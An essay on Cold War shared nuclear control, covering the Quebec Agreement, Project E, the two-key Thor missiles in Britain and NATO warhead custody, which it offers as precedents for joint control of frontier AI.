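# Dual-key nuclear weapons, Urenco and Intelsat as precedents for shared control of AI

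## What joint control of a technology means

Joint control of a technology means that no single party can use it, or make a major decision about it, without another party's agreement. Governments have tried this with dangerous or costly technologies. Between 1958 and 1963, Britain and the United States kept Thor nuclear missiles in England under a dual-key system, in which a launch required separate actions by a British and an American officer. The United States has for decades kept nuclear bombs at air bases in Europe for allied aircraft to carry in a war. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed in 1970 to enrich uranium together through the company Urenco, and from 1964 a growing group of states jointly owned the Intelsat communications satellites. Some writers on artificial intelligence now propose joint control of the most capable AI systems.

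Arrangements like these are usually called "sharing", a word that covers very different practices. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot* (Hood, 2026), a study of whether international law permits nuclear sharing, lists the nuclear practices. A nuclear-armed state may station weapons on another state's territory, give that state access to them, let it join in decisions and planning, train its soldiers to use them, or let those soldiers use them. A host state (one on whose territory another state's weapons or plants stand) could accept the weapons without getting anything else on the list. In Article I of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, the nuclear-armed parties promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, and separately not to transfer "control over such weapons". Governments still disagree about which of the practices amount to control.

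### Four powers

"Sharing" can be split into four powers. Custody is physical possession and guarding of the technology. A veto is the power to stop a use or a decision, but not to carry it out. The ability to act alone is the power to use the technology or make a decision without anyone else's consent. A share of ownership or votes gives its holder a claim on the property or the profits, or a say in the body that runs it.

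Suppose a jeweller owns most of a diamond and keeps it in a safe in a room she rents. The safe has two locks and opens only when both are unlocked. She holds one key, and her landlord, who guards the building at night, holds the other. Her brother paid a third of the diamond's price and will get a third of the money if she sells it, but he has no key.

| | Custody | Veto over opening | Can open it alone | Share of ownership |
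|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeweller | No | Yes | No | Two thirds |
| Landlord | Yes | Yes | No | None |
| Brother | No | No | No | One third |

The jeweller and the landlord are keyholders, meaning that the safe cannot be opened unless each of them acts or consents. The brother is not a keyholder, although he owns a third of the diamond and the landlord owns none.

Small changes to the arrangement affect who holds which powers. If the landlord secretly copies the jeweller's key, he can act alone and she loses her veto, though the lease hasn't changed and she may not find out for years. If he can drill the safe open, her veto only delays him and gives someone a chance to hear the drilling. If a locksmith alters the safe so that either key opens it, each can act alone and neither has a veto. If the landlord gives back his key but stays on as night guard, he has only custody, provided he remains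 honest.

A party has a veto if the others cannot proceed without it, even by acting together. A party can act alone if it needs none of the others. If one party can act alone, no other party has a veto. However, the absence of vetoes does not mean that some party can act alone. For example, on a committee of three where any two can decide, no member has a veto and no member can act alone. Under weighted voting, where each member's votes follow its share of use or investment, a member with 40 percent of the votes has a veto over any proposal that needs a two-thirds majority but cannot pass one alone.

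A veto lets a party prevent an action but not compel one. A Cold War ally with a veto over the American warheads on its soil could have stopped their launch, but could not have made Washington fire them in its defence. The nuclear powers worried instead about being blocked. *No Annihilation Without Representation*, an article on how NATO would have decided to use nuclear weapons during the Cold War, describes an alliance that wanted to consult its non-nuclear members properly but feared that giving them a veto would make the deterrent less credible. Consultation is weaker than a veto because the party that asks for an opinion can ignore it.

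Britain held a veto over the use of American atomic bombs for a little over two years. Under the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, between Churchill and Roosevelt, neither country was to use an atomic bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. On 4 July 1945 Field Marshal Sir Henry Maitland Wilson formally gave British consent to the use of the bomb against Japan. That November President Truman and Prime Minister Attlee replaced "mutual consent" with "prior consultation". The veto had depended entirely on the American promise, because Britain had no bomb of its own and no custody of the American ones. If Wilson had refused, no lock or British officer would have prevented the Americans from using their bomb.

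### Why states shared at all

A state that can build and run a technology alone would usually prefer to. The suppliers in these arrangements gave up some freedom because they lacked territory, money or legitimacy. Medium-range missiles have to be based within reach of their targets. Some plants and satellite systems cost more than one government wanted to pay, or served more customers than one country had. Other governments object less to a system in which they have a stake, and have less reason to build a rival one. The partners wanted access to a technology sooner or more cheaply than they could get it alone, and a say in what a stronger ally did with it, particularly from their own soil.

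Britain's early nuclear force shows joint control from the partner's side. Britain was getting new bombers faster than it was getting bombs. It had ten atomic bombs in 1955 and fourteen in 1956, and at that rate it would not have had enough for the whole bomber force until 1961. Churchill had foreseen the gap, and at Bermuda in December 1953 he suggested to President Eisenhower that British aircraft carry American weapons in the meantime.

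Britain had already once refused access of this kind because of the condition attached. In 1949 the Americans offered to make some of their bombs available for British use if Britain would curtail its own programme. The offer would have given Britain access to nuclear weapons well before late 1952, the target date for its own bomb. The British Chiefs of Staff refused, arguing that a first-class power should not depend on others for such important weapons. They were protecting what bargaining theorists call an outside option, meaning what a party could do on its own if the joint arrangement ended. Britain made a counter-offer to limit its programme in return for American bombs, but this came to nothing after key American officials opposed it and the police arrested the physicist Klaus Fuchs as a Soviet spy in February 1950.

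### The American law behind the split

American law did much to shape what kind of sharing was possible. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, usually called the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon, closed every ordinary route by which an ally might share in the bomb. It barred the new Atomic Energy Commission from distributing fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium used in bombs, to any foreign government. Nobody could make, transfer or acquire an atomic weapon without the Commission's authority, and nothing in that rule permitted export. Until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed, the United States could not exchange information with other nations even on industrial uses of atomic energy. The Act also created a class of secrets, "restricted data", that included all information about making or using atomic weapons. Anyone who disclosed such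 data to give an advantage to any foreign nation, friendly or not, faced up to twenty years in prison. The Act shut out even the British scientists who had worked on the wartime bomb project.

Congress made an exception for certain restricted data in *Public Law 235* (1951), and the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* further loosened the rules on sharing information while keeping the ban on transferring weapons. Section 92 of the 1954 Act made it unlawful to transfer or export an atomic weapon except as the Commission authorised under section 91. Section 91 let the President send weapons only to the US Department of Defense, so no foreign army could lawfully receive one from the American stockpile. Under section 144, however, the Department of Defense could now give an ally the data it needed to make war plans, train its forces and assess an enemy's nuclear capabilities. That included a bomb's size,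 weight, shape and yield, and the systems that delivered it. Design and manufacture stayed secret, as did any outward feature that would reveal something important about them. Each agreement needed the President's written finding that it posed no unreasonable risk to American security, and then had to lie before a committee of Congress for thirty days.

Permission to disclose a bomb's outward dimensions matters because an air force cannot carry a bomb without knowing its measurements. When the Royal Air Force prepared its Canberra bombers for American bombs, the bomb-bay doors on some aircraft opened a fraction of an inch too little for the bomb's tail fins, so half an inch was cut off each fin.

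A definition near the start of the 1954 Act mattered at least as much. Congress defined "atomic weapon" to exclude the means of transporting or propelling it, where that was a separable part. An ally could therefore own the aircraft or missile, maintain it and train crews for it, while the warhead had to remain American. This is the origin of the split between American custody and allied delivery in the nuclear cases. Congress could still have allowed more, because under section 121 an international arrangement it approved would override any conflicting part of the Act. Sections 91 and 92 contain no rule about guards, locks or keys, so how effective American custody was at a particular base depended on what the armed forces did there.

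Four years later Congress relaxed the law again. Under *Public Law 85-479* (1958) the President could transfer non-nuclear parts of atomic weapons, and nuclear material for use in them, but only to a nation that had already made "substantial progress" in developing such weapons. Other allies could get non-nuclear parts of the wider weapons systems, so long as these would not contribute significantly to their ability to build a bomb. Neither provision covered complete weapons. The United States signed a broad agreement with Britain the next day, and within a year signed narrower ones with Canada, France, West Germany, Greece, the Netherlands and Turkey. Britain, the partner best able to manage without American help, received the most. The US Code still generally bars exchanging restricted data, with listed exceptions, under the heading *Policy of Commission*.

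### Four questions for any such arrangement

People who write about frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time, look to these cases because they expect a similar bargain, in which a few parties hold something dangerous and valuable and the rest want access and a say. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) mentions proposals to carry out some kinds of advanced AI development in a single joint project. Its case studies, though, are of five agreements on nuclear safeguards, US–Russian arms reductions, chemical weapons, biological weapons and export controls, under which each state is mostly responsible for its own holdings. For each agreement, the paper covers its purpose, the powers it created, how members governed it and who broke it.

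Joint control of a technology raises somewhat different questions: who could act alone, who could stop it, how the others would notice a breach, and what happened when the arrangement came under strain.

Who could act alone depends on who was next to the weapon or machine, what lock it had and how long the lock would hold against someone determined to break it. The treaty text is a poor guide to these physical facts. Who can act alone can also change over time. For example, a partner who can run a machine but not repair it can act alone only until the first serious breakdown.

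Even without a key, some parties can block the use of a technology. A host state can refuse the use of its runway, a supplier can withhold spare parts, and a shareholder can vote no. These methods work at very different speeds, and a veto that requires a council meeting can do little to stop a missile that can launch within minutes.

Wasil and colleagues describe two treaties that differ in how easily a breach can be noticed. Under the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, between Washington and Moscow, each side could keep inspectors around the clock at certain of the other's facilities and check every vehicle large enough to carry a forbidden item. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspection process, and the world learned from defectors that the Soviet Union had run a secret biological weapons programme in breach of it. Joint control has an advantage here because the partners'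 own people are often on site, but they can notice a breach only if they are in a position to see it.

Joint control is tested when it becomes inconvenient to one of the parties. Wasil and colleagues report that the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, while Iran was still complying, and that Russia suspended its part in the New START arms treaty in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. In both cases the rules were clear enough, but one party decided it could do without them. Joint control of nuclear weapons has never faced its most severe test, a war, and the evidence on how it would work is limited. *No Annihilation Without Representation* finds that NATO deliberately kept its procedure for deciding on nuclear use vague to avoid dividing the allies, and that problems would almost certainly have arisen in a war.

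## Thor missiles in Britain and the two-key launch, 1958–1963

### The veto Britain lost

Britain's wartime veto over the bomb rested on one clause of the *Quebec Agreement* (1943, full text at the Atomic Archive), in which Roosevelt and Churchill promised not to use the bomb against anyone else "without each other's consent". They also promised never to use it against each other.

The papers from November 1945 don't clearly show that Truman and Attlee replaced consent with "prior consultation" that month, as short histories usually say. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a history Arneson wrote as the State Department's adviser on atomic energy, quotes three points from the memorandum that Truman, Attlee and the Canadian prime minister signed on 16 November, none of which concerns the use of the bomb. The leaders wanted "full and effective cooperation",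 kept the Combined Policy Committee that had overseen the wartime partnership, and asked it to suggest arrangements.

The promise of prior consultation seems to be in a second paper, which General Leslie Groves, the head of the American bomb project, worked out with Sir John Anderson, who had travelled with Attlee. According to the US State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*, the American Secretary of War explained that there had been no time to write a formal agreement. The Groves–Anderson paper was preliminary, but he expected it to replace the Quebec Agreement entirely.

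The committee never finished a replacement. Its American members thought they would have to register any new agreement with the United Nations, where talks on international control of atomic energy were under way, and they did not want to help Britain build plutonium reactors in a place so exposed to attack. According to Arneson, the Quebec Agreement lasted until a new understanding superseded it in January 1948, so Britain formally kept its right of consent for longer than people usually say.

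In 1948 the American and British high commands agreed that American bombers would use Britain as a base for nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. In late 1950, with Chinese troops fighting in Korea, Truman told reporters that his government was actively considering using the bomb there, and Attlee flew to Washington. According to declassified records collected by the National Security Archive (2005), an American research group, Truman assured Attlee that he would consult London before any use of the bomb, except if an enemy was attacking the United States. He refused to put this on paper, saying that a man's word "wasn't made any better by writing it down". His advisers then tried to remove the promise from the record of the meeting, but the British would not agree.

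In January 1952 Truman and Churchill publicly agreed that any emergency use of the American air bases in Britain would be a "joint decision" by the two governments, having regard to "the circumstances prevailing at the time". The National Security Archive points out that this wording contained an escape clause. The bombers, crews and commanders on those bases were American, so if a British prime minister had refused consent, only Washington's respect for the agreement would have kept the bombers on the ground.

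### Project E: American bombs in British aircraft

Project E grew out of Churchill's request for American bombs at Bermuda in 1953, and supplied them for British aircraft and crews. The bombs stayed in secure storage areas on RAF airfields, where American personnel guarded and maintained them and prepared them for use. Eisenhower wrote to Macmillan in March 1957 that their release would be "subject to decision by the President in an emergency".

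Each government therefore had a veto. Britain could keep its bombers on the ground, and the American president could keep the bombs in the store. The American veto ended when the guards handed over a bomb, because after that only the British crew was with it. The guards sometimes handed over bombs in peacetime. Some Valiant bombers that Britain assigned to NATO's commander in Europe stood fuelled on quick alert behind a six-foot chain-link fence, with two live American bombs each.

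In 1957 the RAF fitted out 28 Canberra light bombers to carry American bombs. From 1958 it also had American bombs at three bases of the V-force, the heavy bombers that made up Britain's strategic deterrent, where the conditions attached to the bombs soon became a problem. The RAF wanted to scatter its bombers to remote airfields in a crisis so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all at once, but it could hardly do that when American guards had to watch the bombs until the President released them. The larger objection was that about half of the British deterrent would work only if the President agreed. One British fear in those years was that the Americans might not come to Britain's defence in time, and a force that needed American consent could not protect against that.

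Britain took American bombs out of the V-force in 1962, when it had enough megaton weapons of its own to replace them. Bombers assigned to NATO kept their American bombs for several more years. Britain could give up the arrangement fairly easily because it had never stopped making its own bombs.

### The bargain over Thor

Thor was an American ballistic missile with a range of about 1,500 nautical miles, too short to reach the Soviet Union from the United States. Britain was developing a longer-range missile, Blue Streak, but it was still years from being ready. Macmillan and Eisenhower agreed in principle at Bermuda in March 1957 to put Thors in Britain. Both leaders had reason to want an agreement they could announce, because the Suez crisis a few months earlier had badly damaged relations between their countries.

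The British saw Thor as a step towards their own missile deterrent, while the Americans saw it as an addition to Strategic Air Command, the US Air Force's nuclear bomber force. The first American plan was for 120 missiles in eight squadrons, four of them American. British politicians disliked the prospect of Americans launching missiles from Britain on their own. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, and the Eisenhower administration came under heavy domestic pressure to deploy missiles. Eight days after the launch, the administration dropped the American squadrons from the plan. Washington needed British sites quickly, and Britain probably had its greatest influence over the terms at this point.

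In December 1956 the chief of staff of the US Air Force suggested to his British counterpart that Thor warheads be available on the same conditions as the Project E bombs. Duncan Sandys, who became minister of defence soon afterwards, accepted. Macmillan defended the arrangement in the House of Commons on 1 April 1957, in a debate recorded in Hansard as *Bermuda Talks*. He argued that Britain would have more control over the rockets than over the American bombers that a Labour government had let in. The bombers were entirely American, and Britain had only an agreement about their use. The rockets would be British property with British crews, and the Americans would have "a negative control" through the warhead, meaning a veto.

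The Labour MP Reginald Paget called it an intense humiliation for an ally to trust Britain with a weapon but not with the ammunition. His colleague Richard Crossman said that a force Britain could fire only jointly made the country less independent. Macmillan answered that the Thors would add to the British bombers, not replace them. In Hansard's *Guided Missiles*, another member asked Sandys why the government had allowed Washington a veto over the RAF. Sandys replied that the restrictions were similar to those on American bombers in Britain. This was a poor answer, because Britain might want to stop the American bombers, whereas with Thor the Americans might want to stop Britain.

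British warheads would have removed the American veto, and Macmillan pointed out that nothing in the deal prevented Britain from making them. British officials had found the year before that a British warhead would be heavier and cut the missile's range to about 1,250 nautical miles. The defence ministry's chief scientific adviser thought such a missile useless. In February 1958 Sandys told the Commons that Britain was not planning a warhead for Thor, so launching the missile would require American consent for as long as it was in service.

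### What the 1958 agreement provided

The two governments signed the agreement on 22 February 1958. The UK Government's *Exchange of Notes concerning the Supply of Intermediate Range Ballistic Missiles* (1958) contains the full text, a memorandum of ten short paragraphs. The United States would supply the missiles, the specialised equipment and the training, and Britain would provide the sites. British personnel would man and operate the missiles, and Britain would own them as soon as it was able to do this. The warheads would remain in "full United States ownership, custody and control". The agreement would run for at least five years, after which either government could end it on six months' notice.

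Under paragraph 7, launching the missiles would be "a matter for joint decision by the two Governments". They would decide "in the light of the circumstances at the time" and with regard to Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, under which an attack on one ally counts as an attack on all.

The wording of paragraph 7 is nearly the same as the 1952 formula for the American air bases, including the phrase about circumstances. On its own, it would have given Britain no firmer control over Thor than over the American bombers, and Washington no firmer control than London. The paragraphs on crews and custody gave both countries firmer control because they put people from both at the launch site and gave each of them a necessary task.

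Sandys presented the agreement to the Commons two days later. He promised that nobody would launch the missiles except by "a joint positive decision of both Governments" (Hansard, 1958), and stressed that he meant governments and not military commanders. Asked how this would work, he said only that there would be special arrangements for rapid consultation. George Brown, for the opposition, rightly complained that Britain would have much less control over the Thors than over its own V-bombers.

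The force had 60 missiles at 20 RAF stations in eastern England, with one squadron of three missiles at each station. Four main bases, at Feltwell, Hemswell, Driffield and North Luffenham, each supported four smaller sites on old wartime airfields. Each missile had a 1.44-megaton warhead, nearly a hundred times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

Targeting mixed British and joint control more than any other part of the arrangement. Some British officers had feared that the American general who commanded NATO forces in Europe would end up controlling the missiles, and the two sides agreed to assign them to RAF Bomber Command. Britain was responsible for choosing targets, but Bomber Command chose them jointly with Strategic Air Command's division in Britain. Sandys told the Commons that the two commands were already coordinating their plans. Under the war plan in force from August 1962, Britain's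 bombers and Thors were together assigned 16 cities, 44 airfields, 10 air defence centres and 20 missile sites.

### How the two keys worked

American law required the United States to keep custody of the warheads, and the obvious way to do this was to store them all under American guard at RAF Lakenheath in Suffolk. In a crisis, crews would then have had to take 60 warheads to 20 sites, some of them in Yorkshire, and prepare the missiles for launch, which could have taken up to 57 hours. A Soviet missile could reach England in minutes, and the Thors were easy to destroy because they stood above ground.

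The two air forces solved this by keeping the warheads at the launch sites and putting a US Air Force officer with a key in each launch crew. An RAF officer's key started the missile and the American's key armed the warhead. The time needed to launch fell to 15 minutes. American custody had relied on a locked store many miles from the missile, but at the moment of launch it now relied on one officer with a key in a trailer.

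Harrington Museum's *Thor in the United Kingdom*, a history of the force from near one of the old launch sites, sets out the sequence. The RAF Launch Control Officer turned his key to "Start", which began an automatic countdown in five phases:

1. The system checked the equipment and the targeting data and aligned the guidance.
2. The shelter rolled back and the missile rose upright.
3. Kerosene fuel and liquid oxygen flowed into the missile.
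4. The missile switched to internal power, the crew checked the target, and the American Authentication Officer turned his key from "Peace" to "War".
5. The oxygen tank topped up, the tanks came up to pressure, the engines started and the missile took off.

The two officers got their orders separately, so neither had to take the other's word that the other's government had agreed. The Prime Minister's order went to the RAF crew as a coded message through Bomber Command's headquarters at High Wycombe. The President's order went to the American officer in a similar code through Strategic Air Command's 7th Air Division, also at High Wycombe.

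| | RAF crew alone | American officer alone |
|---|---|---|
| Start the countdown, raise and fuel the missile | Yes | No |
| Arm the warhead | No | Yes, with his key |
| Launch the missile with a live warhead | No | No |
| Prevent a launch | Yes | Yes |

An RAF crew needed the American key only late in the launch sequence. Without it, they could raise the missile, fuel it and hold the countdown just under three minutes from lift-off. They could hold there for about two hours before the liquid oxygen froze some of the components, and the missile then needed six hours to thaw.

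The American officer could do much less by himself. He could not start a countdown, and turning his key on a missile that nobody was launching would have achieved very little, because the warhead got its final arming signal from the guidance system in flight.

The American veto was weaker than the British one against a partner willing to cheat, because the British crew outnumbered the American officer and could have taken his key. He could not have taken over the crew and run its equipment alone. The agreement did not address this, and in practice the safeguards were British discipline and the certainty of a catastrophic breach with Washington. Coded locks, which could have kept a warhead safe even from someone holding the key, were introduced later and elsewhere.

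The United States also had a slower veto, because all the spare parts came from America through an air force depot in California. Britain owned the missiles and could have refused to launch them, but it could not have kept them working for long against American wishes.

RAF crews never completed the launch procedure in Britain. They could not load kerosene into the missiles because it would have left residue that nobody in Britain had the facilities to clean out, so in exercises they diverted it into a tanker. For live firings they went to California, where they launched 21 missiles without nuclear warheads between April 1959 and June 1962. The first landed 93 nautical miles from its target, but most of the later ones succeeded.

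### October 1962

The Cuban missile crisis was the most serious strain the arrangement faced. Strategic Air Command went to DEFCON 3, a heightened state of alert, on 22 October 1962, and to DEFCON 2, one step short of war, on 24 October. RAF Bomber Command, under Air Marshal Sir Kenneth Cross, did not move to its own equivalent of DEFCON 3 until 27 October. Normally, 45 to 50 Thors were ready to fire within 15 minutes. Bomber Command raised the number to 59, all but a training missile at Feltwell, without changing the formal alert condition.

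The British military could ready the missiles without asking Washington, because the 1958 agreement covered only the decision to launch. Washington, in turn, did not need British consent to put Strategic Air Command one step short of war. As a result, the RAF officer at each launch site belonged to a force at a lower alert than that of the American who held the other key. This did not make an unauthorised launch possible, since it still took both keys. But either government could bring its half of the system closer to use without the other, and Moscow could have reacted to those preparations whether or not London and Washington had agreed on them.

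The procedure for consultation was also about launching. Macmillan had asked Eisenhower in April 1958 for something firmer than the 1952 formula, and within two months the diplomats Robert Murphy and Sir Patrick Dean had written one. It covered British forces with American warheads as well as American forces in Britain, according to *A matter of joint decision*, a historical article on the agreement. According to the National Security Archive, the President and the Prime Minister would confer by telephone if circumstances allowed, with one process for a long warning of attack and another for a short one. On short warning, commanders could send bombers off at once, but the aircraft would turn back at a set line unless they received definite orders to go on. This part of the scheme was no use for Thor, because a missile cannot be called back.

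Macmillan and Kennedy spoke by telephone during the Cuban missile crisis, mostly about diplomacy. Macmillan offered to immobilise the Thors temporarily if that would help reach a settlement, but Kennedy did not accept the offer. After the crisis, Bomber Command reduced the number of missiles on 15-minute readiness to 39.

### Withdrawal in 1963

The decision to scrap the Thors came before the crisis and was not part of its settlement. Under the original terms, the US Air Force paid to maintain the missiles for five years, after which Britain would have to pay for maintenance and organise its own supplies. On 1 May 1962 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told the British defence minister, Harold Watkinson, that the United States would not support Thor after 31 October 1964. American long-range missiles were coming into service, and he did not expect Thor to add much after 1965.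 Watkinson replied that Britain would phase the missiles out, and the government announced this on 1 August. The last squadrons stood down on 23 August 1963. Aircraft flew the missiles back to the United States, which used most of them to launch payloads into space.

The RAF considered keeping the Thors. They were equivalent to about seven and a half squadrons of V-bombers, and without them only 14 bombers would be on quick alert. But the missiles were above ground, slow to fuel and impractical to move into silos. Senior RAF officers had always preferred bombers, and running the force without American support would have been expensive. Britain owned the missiles and so had a formal right to keep them, but it could do nothing about the American veto over launch. The arrangement ended because the United States decided to stop supplying it.

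Britain had also cancelled its Blue Streak missile in 1960. The United States then cancelled the air-launched missile that Britain had planned to buy instead, and in December 1962 the two governments agreed at Nassau that Britain could buy Polaris submarine missiles. These would carry British warheads, so no American officer would hold a second key.

### Cruise missiles without a second key

In 1979 NATO decided to put American ground-launched cruise missiles in Western Europe, with 160 due to come to Britain. A cruise missile is a small pilotless jet that flies low to its target. The first arrived at Greenham Common in Berkshire in November 1983. The missiles, warheads and crews were all American. Britain had no key, but under a 1952 understanding the use of American bases in an emergency was a matter for joint decision.

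Some opponents of cruise missiles would have accepted them with a British key, and they could point to Thor as proof that this was possible. In February 1983 Lord Kennet asked the government what the Thor dual key had cost the United States, and what an equivalent British "finger on the safety catch" would cost for cruise missiles. Lord Belstead replied in writing that Britain had owned and manned the Thors and had paid nearly all the costs of owning and operating them, except for the small American force that guarded the warheads (Hansard, 1983). Providing 160 cruise missiles on those terms, he said, would take about £1,000 million of capital and tens of millions a year to run.

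I don't think this would have satisfied anyone who had read the 1958 debate. 

Sandys had told the Commons then that the United States would supply the missiles and specialised equipment at its own expense, and that Britain's total capital outlay would be about £10 million. Ownership passed to Britain under an American military aid programme, and the US Air Force paid for maintenance. Britain manned the Thors and provided the sites but paid nothing for the missiles. The £1,000 million was the price of buying the missiles, whereas Kennet had asked about a safety catch. Thor had combined a British key with British ownership, but one does not obviously require the other. Giving a British officer a lock on an American missile would have reversed the Thor arrangement and cost much less than buying the missile.

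Critics argued that a promise gave Britain less control than a key. An officer who has to turn a key can stop a launch by refusing at the last moment. A prime minister who has only a promise must hear of the plan in time, object, and rely on the President to respect the objection. The 1952 wording weakened the promise further, because the Americans would judge, with only minutes to decide, whether circumstances allowed a joint decision.

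American records support the critics. In 1953, Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, refused a request from Churchill's government to renew Truman's private promise to Attlee. They would reaffirm only the public formula about the bases, partly because they saw no point in "whetting the appetite of other NATO countries" for a veto. A State Department official preparing for the 1958 talks wrote that the United States could not accept any limit on its freedom of action. The National Security Archive concludes that Washington would not agree to a veto over any of its nuclear forces, even those in Britain, if it thought it had to retaliate quickly against a sudden attack, which is when a British government would most have wanted one.

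Defenders of the promise also had some evidence. British governments asked for it again whenever a new president or prime minister took office, and as far as anyone knows, presidents always accepted the changes London proposed. Macmillan had it extended to the American missile submarines at Holy Loch in Scotland, which a key on the cruise missiles would not have covered. A president who broke the promise would also have been attacking from the territory of an ally he had just deceived. These are reasons to expect the promise to hold in most circumstances, but they are weaker for a surprise attack, when a president might have only minutes to decide and might care less about the alliance afterwards.

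In 1983 the public could not check the procedure behind the promise because the Murphy–Dean agreement was still secret. The American government released it only in 1997, with passages removed, after the National Security Archive appealed.

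## American warheads with NATO forces before and after coded locks, 1954–1963

Thor was one of several systems in which an ally owned the missile or aircraft and the United States owned the warhead. The first American warheads committed to NATO reached Europe in September 1954, according to Kristensen, Korda and colleagues in *Nuclear weapons sharing, 2023*. The National Security Archive's *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part I* reports that in the 1950s the West German and Italian governments raised no objections to the weapons and did not even ask when or how the Americans might use them.

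### The stockpile plan

In November 1957, a month after Sputnik, the American military first had to work out how to guard warheads meant for allied forces. *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), a formerly top-secret account by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), describes the plan the Joint Chiefs of Staff proposed. American personnel would keep custody of the warheads and maintain them, while the allies would provide the storage sites and protect them against enemy troops and saboteurs. Secretary of State Dulles offered a stockpile on these terms to the NATO heads of government in Paris that December, and they accepted.

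If war came, the United States would release the warheads to NATO's Supreme Allied Commander in Europe, for allied units to use. He was an American general who also commanded US forces in Europe. As NATO commander he planned how allied forces would use the warheads, and as US commander he led the units that guarded them and would hand them over.

Before it could station warheads for an allied unit, the United States needed three agreements with the ally:

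- An agreement for cooperation, which had to go before Congress, covered the secret data that the ally needed for planning and training.
- A stockpile agreement between the two governments set the rules for bringing in, storing, guarding and releasing the warheads, and divided the costs.
- A technical arrangement between the two air forces, armies or navies covered practical matters such as operating procedures, housing and access roads.

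The President also had to approve sending the warheads abroad, usually through a yearly plan. The first storage arrangements had required much less paperwork. In 1947 the heads of the British and American air forces agreed orally to build storage for atomic weapons in Britain, and two years later an American general arranged with the RAF to bring in complete bombs.

The agreements all depended on the term "custody", which does not appear in the Atomic Energy Act. Section 92 of the Act instead barred any foreign government from possessing an American atomic weapon. NATO's military headquarters defined custody as enough American control over access to a weapon that getting it, or information about it, without authorisation would take an act of force. Nobody specified how much force, so under this definition a few American guards could have custody of a weapon on an ally's base, surrounded by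 the ally's troops.

### Bombs on quick alert

The definition caused little trouble with slower weapons. The warheads for short-range missiles stayed in storage in peacetime. If an American commander allowed crews to fit them to the missiles in a crisis, the American custodian kept back a part the warhead needed to detonate and put it in only after receiving an authenticated order. The Defense Department wanted its custodians to keep back such a part from every weapon, unless doing so would be a "gross violation of the principle of military readiness".

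Aircraft on quick alert came under that exception. By early 1960 General Lauris Norstad, the NATO commander, had authorised capable allies to keep two aircraft per squadron ready to take off within 15 minutes, and some could stand with American bombs already attached. An American custodian had to keep the bombs under his control until Norstad released them, but the aircraft and the pilot belonged to the ally.

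American officials and members of Congress disagreed about whether this was legal. The Defense and State Departments said that a guarded aircraft on the ground met the custody requirement, and that the President could let it take off if an attack was imminent. Representative Chet Holifield, of the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, thought that guarding a parked aircraft was nearly as good as guarding a storage bunker, but he had no doubt that the United States lost possession once the aircraft took off. Senator Clinton Anderson, the committee's chairman, believed that the United States shared possession as soon as it attached the bomb to the aircraft.

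Anderson drafted a bill that would have let the President share possession if Congress approved. The Eisenhower administration opposed it. In December 1960 the administration told the committee that a law on joint possession would limit American freedom of action, according to a State Department summary. It wanted to keep the alert aircraft without asking Congress for permission.

The committee did stop one project, the administration's plan to supply Britain with the Genie, a nuclear rocket that British interceptors would fire at enemy bombers. The administration planned to put American warheads on aircraft under British operational control in peacetime and to keep the agreement secret, partly so that other allies would not learn how much Britain was getting. The committee objected strongly, and the project ran out of money in the summer of 1960.

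### The 1960 inspection

In November and December 1960, Holifield and four other committee members visited more than 15 nuclear weapon installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. The acting chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission went with them, and consultants from the Los Alamos and Livermore weapons laboratories helped with the report. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961) sent the findings to President Kennedy on 15 February 1961. In the accompanying letter, it described the system as "fictional" custody and warned of unauthorised use and accidental detonation.

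The report said that the United States had so little possession of the weapons on quick alert that there was "serious doubt" whether the arrangement was lawful. Defense Department witnesses had told Congress in 1958 that the nuclear parts would be kept separate from the aircraft or missiles that carried them, but two years later allied aircraft were carrying complete bombs. Kristensen and colleagues interpret the findings to mean that some allies could have launched weapons on their own, particularly the ones on alert aircraft.

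The congressmen also found practical problems. The American commander in Paris depended on Europe's commercial telephone network to control warheads with units in Italy and elsewhere, according to *N.A.T.O. Allies Have Nuclear Warheads*, a 1965 newspaper account. Allied crews were getting little of the secret data they were entitled to, even where an agreement for cooperation was in force. The committee wanted training manuals in the crews' own languages and more Americans who could deal with an accident.

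Norstad had ordered the alert in January 1960, and it went into effect in July. The committee complained that nobody had told it promptly. It also found that the United States had signed stockpile agreements with some countries without an agreement for cooperation. Other important terms were in arrangements between armed forces, which Congress never saw. The committee wanted the basic rules on custody in agreements between governments that Congress could review.

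The executive branch had a partial defence. It had told the committee about the stockpile plan from the start, and at hearings in early 1960 the members had seemed to accept its definition of custody, except for aircraft in the air. The State Department also wrote in its summary that the congressmen went to Europe with preconceptions and "found what many of them hoped to find". But the department was in a poor position to judge, because the representative it sent to see typical sites got only as far as Paris. Norstad had objected to an inspection by Americans alone. Both sides agreed that American bombs were on allied aircraft, but disagreed about whether the law allowed it.

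The committee listed six possible systems, ranging from complete American possession to handing weapons over to individual allies. The third, "continuation of current fictional custody arrangements", was the one then in use. The committee wanted the government to choose a system openly, not necessarily the strictest, and to change the law if needed. It also recommended putting a new kind of lock on every American nuclear weapon in NATO Europe.

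### Kennedy's halt

Four days before leaving office, Eisenhower approved a plan to send more nuclear weapons to bases at home and abroad. The Atomic Energy Commission held it up in February 1961 to give Kennedy time to review it. On 20 May Kennedy let the plan proceed for American forces but refused to send additional weapons for allied forces until officials had studied NATO's strategy.

The halt did not apply to weapons the allies already had, so the aircraft could stay on alert. It also affected the allies less than it might have, since many of their units were late in becoming ready to use the weapons.

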